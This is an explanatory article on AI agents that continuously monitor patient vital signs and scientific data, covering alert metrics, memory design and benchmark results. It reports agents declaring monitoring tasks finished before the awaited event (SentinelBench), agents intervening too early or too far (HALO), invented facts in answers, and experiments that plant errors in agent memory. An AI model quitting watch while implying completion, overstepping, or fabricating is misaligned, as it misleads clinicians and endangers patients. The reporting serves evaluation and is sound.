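# AI agents that monitor clinical and scientific data streams: how they work, how they fail and how they are assured

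## What a monitoring agent is and why it is wanted

A monitoring agent is an AI system that repeatedly checks a data stream, which is a series of measurements or records that keep arriving, and decides without waiting for a request whether to alert someone or act. The data might be a hospital patient's blood pressure and blood tests, a telescope's reports of objects that have changed brightness, or a laboratory instrument's readings. Each time the agent checks the stream and chooses to alert, act or do nothing is called a decision point. An agent that checks a patient once an hour has 24 decision points a day, and at nearly all of them the right choice is to do nothing.

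Most people know AI in a different arrangement, where someone types a question to a large language model (LLM) and reads its answer. An LLM is a model trained on text that can interpret records, call software tools and write explanations. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026) uses the word "heartbeat" for the component that separates the two arrangements. It determines whether an agent runs when someone prompts it or on its own schedule.

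Moving from a chatbot to a monitoring agent is a small technical change, but it removes a check that chatbot users hardly notice they are making. A person who asks a chatbot a question is waiting for the answer, has some idea what a good one would look like, and can ignore a bad one. Nobody is waiting for a monitoring agent's alert, which reaches a nurse who is busy with someone else and must first work out what the problem is supposed to be. If the agent misses a patient's bleeding, it sends no alert, just as it would if the patient were healthy, so the nurse has nothing to check.

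Not sending an alert is therefore a decision, and testers have to score it. *VitalAgent*, a system for wearable heart monitors, has one mode that answers questions and another that monitors the data. To test alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, *VitalAgent* (2026) measures the share of real episodes that passed without an alert and the number of alerts per hour that matched no episode. A test of question answering has no equivalent of the first measure.

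### One cycle on one patient

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward the evening after a bowel operation. Her mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries across a heartbeat) was 88 mm Hg before surgery. It is 80 at 18:00, when a nurse does the round, and falls to 74 at 19:00 and 69 at 20:00. The next round is at 22:00.

The cycle begins when data arrive: the reading of 69, a heart rate that has climbed from 78 to 104, and a blood test showing less haemoglobin than in the morning. The agent then updates its assessment of the patient. Her epidural can lower blood pressure by itself but would not explain the drop in haemoglobin, whereas blood loss would explain all three changes. The agent next decides whether to wait for another reading or send an alert now, and it messages the nurse's phone at 20:05. The nurse examines the patient and calls the surgeon,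 who orders blood at 21:30. New readings arrive, changed by the treatment, and the cycle starts again.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes a simpler version that runs in Duke University's hospitals. Every 20 minutes, the software pulls new data on each patient in a step-down unit, a ward between general and intensive care. It recalculates the patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours and automatically pages staff if the risk is above a set threshold. It then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours, to avoid overburdening staff and to let new data build up. If the patient steadies after the first page but worsens three hours later, the software can't send a second page until the six hours are over.

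The updating step matters because a low reading means different things in different people. In *Postoperative hypotension in patients recovering from noncardiac surgery*, Flick, Stemmler and colleagues (2026) put hourly automatic cuffs on 1,002 surgical patients in Hamburg and hid the ward readings from the staff. Mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg at least once in the first three days in 37.7% of the patients. An alarm set at 75 would have gone off for 73.3% of all the patients, and one set at 55 for 9.1%. Patients who dipped below 65 had about the same overall rate of complications as the others (28.3% against 27.1%), though more of them went unexpectedly to intensive care (15 patients, against 8 in the larger group that stayed above 65). Flick and colleagues also cite earlier work in which about half of the patients with low pressure after surgery had also been below 65 before surgery.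 A reading of 64 is ordinary for someone like that, even though 69 is a bad sign for the woman on the ward.

The last step, the response, also needs judgement. Scientific American describes a nurse named Hart who refused to give the fluids that a protocol called for after an AI alert. The alert had found a real problem, but Hart thought the standard response was dangerous for that patient. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

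### Four measures

Suppose the agent monitors a 25-bed ward for a week, or 175 patient-days. Ten patients deteriorate. The agent sends 40 alerts, 12 of them for real deteriorations. Those 12 cover eight of the ten patients, because some patients trigger more than one alert.

| Measure | What it is | On this ward |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The share of real events that the agent caught | 8 of 10, or 80% |
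| Precision | The share of alerts that matched a real event | 12 of 40, or 30% |
| Alert burden | How many alerts staff receive, per patient-day or per event caught | 0.23 per patient-day, or 5 per event caught |
| Lead time | The time between an alert and the event or treatment it anticipated | 85 minutes for the woman above |

A monitoring system can raise its recall by issuing more alerts, so a recall figure means little without the alert burden. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a plain threshold rule over past intensive care records. The rule caught 84.6% of episodes of organ failure and similar decline, but issued 45.3 alerts for each one caught. Blocking repeat alerts for 12 hours reduced that to 5.9 alerts, but also lowered recall to 69.7%.

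Lead time can also mislead if it is measured to the start of treatment, because slower doctors make the agent look better. If the surgeon had waited until 23:30 to order blood, the same alert would have had a lead time of nearly three and a half hours.

### Three generations

Patient monitoring predates AI. The first generation of automated alarms used fixed thresholds and went off when a measurement crossed a limit set in advance. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at a North Carolina hospital that set the thresholds at a mean arterial pressure below 65, a heart rate above 110 and an oxygen saturation below 90%. Alerts went to the nurses' phones, and if a patient's own nurse did not deal with one, it went to the other nurses on the floor and then to the unit manager. Hospitals also use early warning scores,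 which are simple sums that staff once worked out by hand on paper charts. 360info's *When an AI can call code blue* reports that these scores call doctors out unnecessarily and can miss a vital sign that is getting worse but is still in the normal range. A fixed threshold also misses the woman on the ward at 20:00, whose pressure is falling fast but is still above 65.

In the second generation, a computer learns from the records of past patients which combinations of measurements came before a decline. It then uses a patient's record to compute a deterioration score, which estimates the risk of serious decline. Duke's pager system works this way, as does one at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Intensive care physicians at Mount Sinai visit the 15 patients with the highest scores every day and advise the staff who look after them, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make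 Better Decisions and Save Lives*.

The third generation consists of LLM agents with tools and memory. Such an agent can read a nurse's free-text note, use a kidney function calculator, recall that it raised the same problem an hour ago, and write out its reasons. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems with at least one of these features: steps that feed into later steps, calls to outside tools, memory, or several cooperating modules. A system that only produces a prediction, such as a deterioration score, would not qualify. The distinction matters less to the nurse who receives the alert, since software decides when to send it in both cases.

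Fixed alarms and deterioration scores have years of live hospital use behind them, but LLM agents mostly do not. Xu and colleagues reviewed 223 studies of healthcare agents of all kinds and found the research concentrated in benchmarks and controlled tests. ICUGuardian, the LLM agent that Yang and colleagues built for intensive care, had a recall of 78.7% for coming treatments, measured on replayed records. There are some exceptions. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* reports that agents at Ochsner Health, a hospital group, continuously review the patient lists of primary care practices, a calmer setting than a ward at night. What hospitals have learned from older systems about tired staff and ignored alarms probably applies to LLM agents too, because the same staff will use them, but accuracy figures for one kind of system do not apply to the other.

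### How much the agent may do

Hospitals and laboratories also have to settle how much authority to give the agent. Four steps cover most of the range.

1. **Notify.** The agent tells someone, who decides what to do. Duke's pages are of this kind.
2. **Summon a team.** The agent's output sends people to the bedside. For the falling blood pressure this would mean calling the rapid response team, hospital staff with critical-care skills who come to a ward patient who may be getting worse. Mount Sinai's daily visits to the 15 highest scores are a scheduled form of it.
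3. **Act within preset limits.** The agent changes something itself, inside bounds that clinicians have fixed, such as raising the rate of a drip up to a prescribed maximum. Updoc, a company with a contract under ADVOCATE, a US government programme to build an AI agent for heart failure, plans to have a rules system written by clinicians check every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect, according to ARPA-H, the health research agency that runs the programme.
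4. **Act freely.** The agent chooses the treatment or the experiment, and people learn of it afterwards. None of the hospital systems above has this authority.

A monitoring agent's authority to act does not depend on how sophisticated it is. An implanted defibrillator follows fairly simple rules about heart rhythm and shocks the heart without human approval, while ICUGuardian can reason from clinical guidelines but only sends alerts.

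*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a different scale for medical LLMs in general, from explaining medical terms, through organising records and giving recommendations, to drafting an order and queuing it for a human signature. The scale suits software that people consult, but it has no separate level for summoning a team. Summoning a team needs no signed order but takes skilled people away from other patients, so a monitoring agent can do harm even if it cannot change treatment.

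### The case for continuous watching

A nurse on an ordinary ward has several patients and cannot observe them all continuously. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, the protocol for a randomised trial, gives the standard interval between observations as four to eight hours. It also cites a European study in which 73% of the surgical patients who died in hospital had never reached intensive care. Khanna and colleagues cite earlier studies that recorded vital signs continuously but hid them from staff. In these studies, checks every four hours missed about half of the sustained episodes of low blood pressure and more than 90% of the episodes in which oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for a full hour.

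Outside hospitals, months can pass between a patient's checks. *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI agents in cardiology, calls the move from occasional visits to continuous care perhaps the most distinctive thing that agents offer. Specialists are also scarce. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Almost Half of US Counties Have No Cardiologists* (2024), 1,454 of the 3,143 counties in the United States have none, and their residents face an average round trip of 87 miles to the nearest one. These counties are home to 22 million people, roughly one American in fifteen, so the share of counties overstates the shortage. Their residents die of heart disease at higher rates, but they are also poorer and have less insurance and fewer primary care clinicians, so the lack of cardiologists can be only part of the reason.

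The problem is extreme at large scientific facilities. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments in the field record hundreds of petabytes a year, and that the fraction they keep can be far below one percent of what the detectors generate. The Rubin Observatory in Chile is designed to issue millions of alerts a night. No staff could inspect this much data by eye, so some automatic selection is already in place, and the open question is how good it can get. A failure to flag something important is also harder to correct here than on a ward, because data that a detector discards are gone, while a missed blood pressure reading stays in the patient's record, where someone may find it later. The particle physics white paper is a bid for funding, and much of what it proposes is still a plan,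 including AI that monitors the experiments and diagnoses their faults.

### Whether more watching is what care lacks

Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE and was senior author of the county study, argues for continuous agents in medicine. Doctors already know how to treat heart failure, and the drugs work. But patients too often lack "access to a clinician who can guide the care," Warraich said in ARPA-H's announcement. Someone has to notice that a patient is retaining fluid and raise the dose that week, even though the next appointment may be months away. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Warraich describes the agent's work as what a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as judging whether a patient is in heart failure or increasing a medication.

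Chunli Dong and Junxiao Yang (2026) doubt that better detection is enough. Their review, *From perception to response*, covers 32 studies of wearable monitors on hospital wards. The studies provide fairly good evidence that the devices find abnormalities that nurses' rounds miss, but much less evidence about the response. Many do not report who went to the bedside, what that person did, or whether staff followed the escalation rules. The results for patients are inconsistent. Dong and Yang also argue that gaps between rounds are not the only cause of delay, since staff lose time when observations are incomplete, scores are not calculated or escalation rules are not followed. Lucas Zier, a physician and researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, reached a similar view from work on hospital readmissions. Synapse (2026) reports Zier's view that finding the patients at risk is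 easier than dealing with what follows once the prediction appears on a clinician's screen.

The trial by Khanna and colleagues gives a little support to both sides. For a year, two wards alternated about every four weeks between live alarms and the same wrist monitors covered and silenced, except for a fail-safe for extreme values. Among the 798 patients analysed, live alarms cut the median time with low oxygen from 103.5 to 70.8 minutes over 48 hours. Time with low blood pressure did not fall significantly, but there was little to cut, because the median patient in both groups spent no time below 65. There were fewer rapid response calls (33 against 44) and transfers to intensive care (21 against 31) with live alarms, but the numbers were too small to be conclusive. The researchers had also meant to record what nurses did when an alarm sounded, the link Dong and Yang found missing elsewhere,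 but could not because the wards' documentation was too poor.

Warraich and the doubters all locate the shortage after detection, in the people who respond. On a ward those people are busy, and an agent that only notifies them adds to their work, so it is useful only if its precision is high. In a county with no cardiologist, a heart failure patient may have nobody to respond to an alert, however accurate it is. Warraich proposes letting the agent supply some of the response itself, which moves it from the first step of authority to the third. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, welcomes AI that helps physicians reach more patients but told reporters that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety." The places that most need such an agent also have the fewest clinicians nearby to notice when it has changed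 a dose wrongly.

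## How an agent keeps watch over hours and days

On the surgical ward, the agent messages the nurse at 20:05, and the surgeon orders blood at 21:30. The agent still has to watch the patient during those 85 minutes, and it could check again after one minute or after an hour. Her blood pressure will probably still be low at the next check, and the nurse would learn nothing new from a second message. But if the transfusion brings her pressure back to 80 by midnight and it falls to 62 at 03:00, the nurse needs to know. The agent can recognise this as a relapse only if it has a record of the first fall and the treatment that followed.

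An agent that watches data continuously must do three things besides interpret it: choose when to look, remember what has happened, and avoid repeating alerts about the same problem. With a chatbot, the user does all three. Duke's pager software uses fixed timers to determine when to check the data and when to hold back alerts. LLM agents can be more flexible, but tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they are bad at waiting and forget a lot unless their designers build ordinary software around them.

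### Choosing when to look

Every check by an LLM agent costs money, because the model has to read the new data and usually a history of its earlier checks. An agent that saves money by checking rarely will find problems late. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with 100 tasks on imitation websites that change on their own while the agent works. In one task, the agent must report when a share price reaches $520. In another, it must watch a jobs page and apply for any new job that mentions a particular piece of software. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, so the agent passes only if it is still watching when the simulation ends after ten minutes.

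The researchers gave each of three models two ways to wait. The first, a sleep command, pauses the agent for as many seconds as the model chooses. With the second, the model describes a condition in plain words, such as the arrival of a new email, and an ordinary program checks for it. The program compares the page with an earlier copy once a second and calls the model only to check the parts that have changed. Completion ranged from 46% for GPT-4o, an older model, with the sleep command to 75% for GPT-5.4 waiting for a condition.

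The gap between the two methods widened when the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes. GPT-5.4 completed 56% of the tasks by sleeping, at a median cost of $4.65 per task, and 69% by waiting for a condition, at $0.48. Sleeping was probably so expensive because the agents made many needless checks. In logs from the ten-minute runs, they paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. Even if every long task had lasted the full 40 minutes, sleeping would cost about $7 an hour, or nearly $170 a day for one patient. The sleeping agents reacted faster, with a median delay of 39 seconds against 55, but the difference would hardly matter on a ward.

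On the longer tasks, most failures by agents using the sleep command came from declaring the job finished before the event had happened. Of the 20 ten-minute tasks that had no event, GPT-5.4 failed six when it used the sleep command and one when it waited for a condition. It sometimes acknowledged in its final report that it had found nothing. Ward staff might not notice that such an agent had stopped watching.

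A simple program that waits on the agent's behalf can check only what is on the page. On tasks where the agent had to open messages or job adverts to find the information, GPT-5.4 did worse waiting for a condition (50%) than sleeping (60%). Much of a patient's record also has to be opened before it can be read. A new heart rate may appear on a summary screen, but a nurse's remark that the patient seems confused is inside a note.

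Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*, published in October 2025, describes another remedy, called SentinelStep. It estimates how often to check based on the task and adjusts the interval as the task goes on. Before each new check, it also restores the agent to its state after the first check so that its history doesn't keep growing. Success rose from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks, though most still failed. Restoring an early state is reasonable when someone is waiting for a price to drop, but on a ward it would discard the last few hours of history, which a doctor needs to tell a falling blood pressure from one that has always been low.

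A model's ability to handle time also seems partly separate from its general ability. Maldaner and colleagues cite results from GAIA2, an earlier benchmark with simulated phone apps, in which GPT-5 solved 42.1% of tasks overall but none of those that depended on timing. Newer models have probably improved on all these success rates. The savings from a better way of waiting should last longer, because they come from consulting the model less often.

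Web tasks can show whether an agent keeps watching when nothing happens, and what resources it uses while waiting. Those findings should apply fairly well to hospitals, but the success rates should not. In SentinelBench the user states the condition in advance, and in most tasks it stays true once it becomes true, so an agent that looks five minutes late can still succeed. Blood pressure, by contrast, can fall and recover between two checks. Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out such brief conditions, as well as conditions that take judgement to recognise, such as whether a bug report is urgent. They also made up the timing of events instead of taking it from real websites. A bedside monitor produces new numbers constantly, so a program that consulted the model at every change would consult it all the time. A SentinelBench task also ends when the agent reports, whereas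 a hospital agent has to keep watching the same patient after the alert.

In the wearable heart monitor *VitalAgent*, a specialised model trained on electrocardiograms screens each ten-second stretch of the recording for atrial fibrillation, and three positive stretches in a row meet the condition for an alert. The LLM runs only when something changes, for example when the heart rate passes 100 beats per minute or the rhythm switches into or out of fibrillation, and then every 200 seconds while the abnormality lasts.

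### Remembering the patient

ICUGuardian, the intensive care agent that Yang and colleagues built, checks each patient at fixed one-hour intervals. Its designers focused on its memory rather than its schedule. An LLM retains nothing between checks except what software feeds back to it, and the patient stays in their test averaged about 2,500 records each. Rereading them all every hour would be slow and expensive, and the model could easily overlook important information.

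ICUGuardian splits the work among five sub-agents, each an LLM with its own instructions and its own selection of clinical tools and guidelines. At the start, the Planner turns the clinicians' instructions into a monitoring plan, which lists the measurements to follow, what counts as deterioration, and what would suggest that the patient needs a particular treatment. Software then locks the plan so that no sub-agent can change it. Every hour, the State-maintenance agent updates an account of the patient by organ system, including trends and current treatments. The Monitoring agent compares this account with the plan and proposes alerts, giving reasons. The Summary agent summarizes events every 12 hours, and the Question-answering agent answers staff questions as they arise.

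The five agents communicate through one shared record, which has separate files for the plan, the patient's state, past alerts, summaries, and questions and answers. For its hourly assessment, the Monitoring agent receives every tracked measurement from the past six hours, a sample from the six hours before that, up to 12 recent alerts and up to four summaries. It can look up older data in the hospital record. Software checks each new entry before saving it to the shared record, for instance to make sure that a score is a number with a time attached.

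Yang and colleagues kept alerts separate from patient data so that the agent would not later treat its own guesses as facts. For example, the agent might warn at 20:00 that a patient may need blood. If that warning were stored in the same file as the laboratory results, the agent might read it at 02:00 as evidence that the patient had been bleeding.

Such errors can be persistent. In experiments outside medicine, *MemDoctor* (2026) planted mistakes in the memory of an agent that answered questions about long illustrated conversations. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distorted entries were still in memory. They raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted entry as evidence. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence to consult, but 10 when another record or the original image still supported the right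 answer. The test used only 20 conversations, but the results support giving an agent a way to go back to the original data.

ICUGuardian can do so. It gets a fresh extract from the hospital record every hour and adds new measurements without overwriting the old ones. Its written assessment of the patient is more exposed to old errors, because the State-maintenance agent works from the previous version when it writes each update. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how a model that rewrites its own notes can carry an incorrect claim into the new version alongside facts that are still valid. It measures both lasting errors and retained facts, which is sensible because a memory that lost everything would have no lasting errors.

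Deleting a bad entry may not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop in which an agent acts on a mistaken rule, stores a record of what it did, and later derives the same rule from that record. On a ward, the loop might begin with a note that a patient's low readings come from a loose cuff. The agent stays silent, and after a few hours its record contains a run of low readings without an alert, which makes the note look correct.

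Wang and colleagues tested what an agent should store by running agents on simulated household, shopping and science tasks with three models. Adding stored rules and summaries to the raw records lowered the success rate in seven of the nine combinations of task and model. In the worst case it fell from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the 9.4% of an agent that kept no experience. They therefore propose storing only what happened, writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. This gave the best result in seven of the nine combinations. It doesn't remove the problem completely, because the raw records can still contain actions that followed from bad guidance. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) similarly traces errors that fade during a long series of exchanges and later come back.

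ICUGuardian follows this advice only in part, since it keeps both raw measurements and summaries. Unlike in a series of shopping tasks, much of what an intensive care agent has to remember is specific to one patient over a few days, so a bad summary has less time to spread. But the replay test of ICUGuardian did not include planted errors, so it did not measure how well the shared record resists them.

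### Holding back repeats

A fixed timer like Duke's blocks a repeat even if the patient has got worse. ICUGuardian ties its silence to the problem and not to the clock. The LLM proposes an alert, and ordinary code then decides whether to send it, using a fixed rule:

- If the patient is already receiving the treatment that the alert is about, the code withholds it.
- If an earlier alert about the same problem is still open, the code withholds the new one unless the record contains fresh evidence, dated after the earlier alert, and shows that the patient has worsened.
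- If the problem is new, or has come back after resolving, the code sends the alert.

In one replayed stay, a mean arterial pressure of 64 mm Hg set off an alert. The pressure recovered to 67 and then fell to 60. The patient was no longer getting norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The rule let ICUGuardian send a second warning, which a fixed timer could have blocked, 78.6 minutes before the staff restarted the drug.

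The rule depends on an accurate record. If the record wrongly lists a drug as running, or leaves a problem open after it has resolved, the rule will silence an alert that the nurse needed.

*VitalAgent* illustrates how many episodes an agent may miss when it suppresses repeat alerts. Its test used 90.2 hours of recordings from 69 people, with 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation. When the specialised model was combined with a rule about the spacing of heartbeats, the condition for an alert was met in 35 episodes, but the system sent an alert in only 12, probably largely because it suppressed repeats. When an LLM could let suppressed alerts through, the number of episodes with an alert rose to 15, but there were also about 40 more alerts that matched no episode. *VitalAgent* concludes that the LLM brought no clear net benefit. A simple heart-rate rule without either model sent alerts in more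 episodes, 24 of the 47, but it also produced the most unmatched alerts, about four an hour.

### ICUGuardian's replay test

Yang and colleagues tested ICUGuardian on 100 past intensive care stays from three American databases. They replayed each stay an hour at a time and hid everything later than the simulated hour, which gave 7,742 hourly decision points over 317.5 patient-days. They mainly compared ICUGuardian with a single agent that had the same model (Qwen3.5), general tools and access to records. The single agent could keep notes from one hour to the next, but it had to decide whether to write them and when to read them.

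The agents had to anticipate 61 new treatments: drugs to raise blood pressure, mechanical ventilation, continuous dialysis and blood products. An alert counted if it came after the first evidence of need and before the treatment began. ICUGuardian caught 78.7% of the treatments with 271 alerts, or 0.9 per patient-day. The single agent caught 41.0% with 876 alerts, or 2.8 per patient-day. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model also working as a single agent, caught 62.3%, still fewer than ICUGuardian, and issued 3,253 alerts, about ten per patient-day. The conventional prediction models in the comparison, trained on 14,785 other stays, each caught less than half of the treatments.

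The largest difference was in recognising decline across several organs. Yang and colleagues used standard formulas for organ failure, sepsis and kidney injury to define 175 such events in the 50 stays from one database. These formulas combine measurements from different parts of the body or compare new values with old ones. ICUGuardian caught 71.4% of the events and the single agent caught 13.1%. None of the other four single-agent models exceeded 22.3%, although all had calculators for the formulas. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, because an agent without a maintained record has to reconstruct the patient's course every hour.

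The conventional threshold rule with a 12-hour block on repeats caught about as many of these events as ICUGuardian, but ICUGuardian needed only 2.6 alerts per event, less than half as many as the rule. Alerts counted even if they came up to two hours after the event, so this part of the test measures prompt recognition, not prediction. ICUGuardian did best on events defined by a single measurement, such as a high potassium level, catching 97.6% of them with 1.2 alerts per event. The single agent caught 78.2% of them with 7.3 alerts per event.

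### Which parts matter

Yang and colleagues removed parts of ICUGuardian and reran it on the 50 stays to find out where the improvement came from. The table shows recall, with the number of alerts in brackets.

| Version | Coming treatments | Decline across organs | Single abnormal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ICUGuardian | 84.0% (104) | 71.4% (319) | 94.8% (76) |
| Written instructions in place of the fixed repeat rule | 72.0% (139) | 48.0% (246) | 91.4% (237) |
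| No State-maintenance agent | 52.0% (152) | 23.4% (206) | 51.7% (184) |
| No Planner | 36.0% (88) | 27.4% (258) | 41.4% (242) |
| Single agent, same model | 40.0% (473) | 13.1% (227) | 84.5% (509) |

The fixed rule is a few lines of conventional code, and for single measurements it reduces noise. When the LLM followed written instructions about repeats instead, recall hardly changed but the number of alerts tripled. The LLM was also worse than the rule at deciding which alerts about organ decline to send. Recall for those alerts fell by 23 points, although the LLM had access to the same record.

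Removing the Planner or the State-maintenance agent hurt performance more. For single measurements, both reduced versions performed worse than the single agent, so dividing the work among several LLMs does not by itself improve performance. Some of the drop from removing the Planner was to be expected, because this also removed the prespecified criteria for deterioration. The treatment figures are imprecise because the 50 stays contained only 25 treatment events, so each event shifts the result by four percentage points.

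### Missed treatments and unmatched alerts

Across all 100 stays, ICUGuardian missed 13 of the 61 treatments. In seven of these cases, it had detected the abnormality but classified the patient as not yet meeting the plan's conditions. For example, it detected one patient's poor clotting but gave no warning of a plasma transfusion because it found no documented bleeding. The replay excluded free-text notes to avoid revealing later events, so a doctor's note about bleeding would not have reached the agent. Three more misses came from inconsistencies in the patient's recorded state or in the alert decision. Two reflected uncertainty about when the need had begun, or the way the test paired alerts with treatments. The repeat rule blocked the alert in the remaining case. Missing one treatment in 61 is a small loss given how many unnecessary alerts the rule prevents, though it could be serious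 for that patient.

Of the 271 treatment alerts, 195 (72%) had no matching treatment event, compared with 722 of 876 (82%) for the single agent. Many of the 195 apparent false alarms may have been reasonable. In 67 cases the patient did receive the treatment at some point in the stay, but its start did not qualify as a test event. Yang and colleagues had excluded treatments that were planned, connected with an operation, already under way or outside the replayed hours.

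The other 128 alerts concerned treatments that the patient never received, and 83 of them coincided with a relevant abnormality, such as low haemoglobin before a transfusion warning. A doctor who sees low haemoglobin may repeat the test or wait a few hours. Hospitals also differ in how readily they transfuse, and blood is sometimes short, so the treatment record doesn't always show what another competent doctor would have done. But an abnormal value doesn't prove that the patient needed treatment, and the other 45 alerts had no relevant abnormality. Clinicians would have to review each of the 128 cases to separate useful warnings from false ones.

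### What three physicians made of the timing

Yang and colleagues asked three intensive care physicians about timing, but not about those 128 alerts. The physicians reviewed 46 pairs of times, each made up of the recorded start of a treatment and the time of an ICUGuardian alert about it. Without knowing which time was which, they saw the record up to each moment, with the treatment itself masked, and rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate a warning would have been.

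The alert times received an acceptable score, 3 or higher, in 82.6% of the 138 assessments. The alerts came a median of 4.84 hours before treatment. In the main planned comparison, alert times averaged 3.70 and treatment times 3.49, a difference that was not statistically significant. Alerts up to six hours ahead scored highest, averaging 3.90, and the few that came more than 12 hours ahead scored below the acceptable level.

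The 82.6% applies only to patients who went on to be treated, so it is not the share of all ICUGuardian's alerts that were appropriate. The physicians could also see all diagnoses for the current admission, regardless of date, which may have made some early warnings look better supported than they would have at the bedside. In two of the databases, blood results entered the replay at the time staff took the sample, before the laboratory could have reported them, so some alerts would have come later in live use.

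The same physicians also asked ICUGuardian 207 questions during the replays, as a doctor might after an unexpected alert, and rated 93.7% of the answers usable. They flagged a possible safety problem in 2.4% of the answers, compared with 8.2% for the single agent. In a larger automated test, with another LLM as the judge, 5.7% of ICUGuardian's answers contained an invented fact or an unsupported diagnosis. Such errors could mislead a nurse who asks for an explanation to check an alert. The physicians' standards differed widely. One rated 18.9% of the answers directly usable, and another 78.9%. With only three raters, any average depends heavily on which physicians were chosen.

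Yang and colleagues acknowledge the small number of physicians and two other limits. They chose stays with many events (a median of five per stay), so the alert counts can be used to compare methods but not to predict the share of correct alerts in an ordinary unit, where events are rarer. The test also replays stays whose course is already fixed, so it cannot show whether an earlier alert would have changed the treatment or helped the patient. ICUGuardian has not yet had a trial in live care.

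### Agents that step in too soon

Outside hospitals, researchers have examined a wider range of models that act without being asked. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 everyday scenarios in which an agent can search a person's emails, calendar, files and other records, then do nothing, remind the person of something, prepare a step or carry it out. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. They accepted 72.88% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 30.38% from the worst. Of the responses they rejected, 61.20% came too early or went too far.

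The two best models did nothing most often, in about three responses out of ten. Seven of the other eight did nothing in 5% of their responses or fewer. Doing nothing took no less effort than intervening. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran an average of 16.7 commands when it correctly did nothing and 14.7 when it correctly intervened. At moments where the annotators judged both Gemini models, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its acceptance rate was 15 points lower.

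This tendency to intervene would cause problems on a ward, where staying silent is nearly always right. HALO doesn't measure how serious those problems would be, because its health scenarios concern everyday life, not clinical decisions. Pei and colleagues also reset each scenario before every checkpoint, so a model's earlier reminders have no effect on later ones, and an agent that would send the same reminder five times in a row gets no extra penalty for the repetition.

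## Deciding when to alert: rare events and false alarms

Most of an agent's alerts in a hospital would be false even if it raised a false alarm only once in every 1,000 checks, a rate that seems far lower than that of the assistants in HALO. If the agent checks each of 400 patients every 15 minutes, it makes 38,400 checks a day and raises an average of 38.4 false alarms. If four patients deteriorate that day and the agent catches 80% of such cases, it sends an average of 3.2 correct alerts. Precision is then 3.2 out of 41.6, or about 8%.

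The agent makes 38,400 checks a day, but only four deteriorations occur. Catching every deterioration would raise precision only to about 9%, while cutting false alarms to one per 10,000 checks would raise it to 45%. Checking more often produces more false alarms if the false alarm rate per check stays the same. A check every five minutes would produce about 115 false alarms a day, with the same four deteriorations to detect.

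A patient who stays five days is checked 480 times. The chance that a stable patient gets through all of them without a false alarm is 0.999^480, or 62%, so about 38% of stable patients would have at least one.

### When false alarms come in runs

The 38% figure assumes that the checks are independent. In practice, a patient whose blood pressure is always low will set off the same alarm at 15:00 and again at 15:15. This correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms but concentrates them in fewer patients. If each false alarm persists for ten checks, the hospital's 38 a day come from about four episodes. A stable patient's chance of having an episode during a five-day stay drops to about 5%, but the nurse of a patient who has one hears the alarm ten times.

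The best remedy depends on whether false alarms mostly come in runs or occur independently. If they come in runs, sending one alert per episode reduces alerts from 38 a day to about four and raises precision to about 45%. If they are independent, that rule achieves almost nothing, but requiring two abnormal readings in a row removes nearly all of them. Requiring two readings works badly on runs because the second reading usually repeats the error.

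In hospital data, repeated observations of the same patient are strongly correlated. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six deterioration scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the northeastern United States. One was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a simple sum of the kind used on paper charts. A NEWS of 5, the usual threshold for moderate risk, occurred in 6.0% of observations and 31.8% of stays. The median stay lasted four days, enough for 24 observations at four-hour intervals. If those observations had been independent, about 77% of stays would have reached a score of 5. The actual share was much lower because the same patients scored high repeatedly, some of them because they really were deteriorating.

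### What AUROC leaves out

Developers usually summarise a score's accuracy with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen observation from before a deterioration scores higher than a randomly chosen one from a patient who stays stable. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that ranks patients at random and 1 for a perfect score.

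The AUROC does not depend on how rare deterioration is, but precision does. Suppose a score flags 80% of the observations that precede a deterioration and 5% of the others. Its precision is 80% if one observation in five precedes a deterioration, and under 2% if one in 1,000 does.

The AUROC also gives most of its weight to thresholds that no hospital could use. At a false-alarm rate of 10% per check, the agent in the example would send 3,840 false alarms a day, yet nine-tenths of the curve's width covers even higher rates. The part of the curve with at most one false alarm per 1,000 checks adds at most 0.001 to the total area. A developer could therefore improve the AUROC substantially without changing the alerts that nurses receive.

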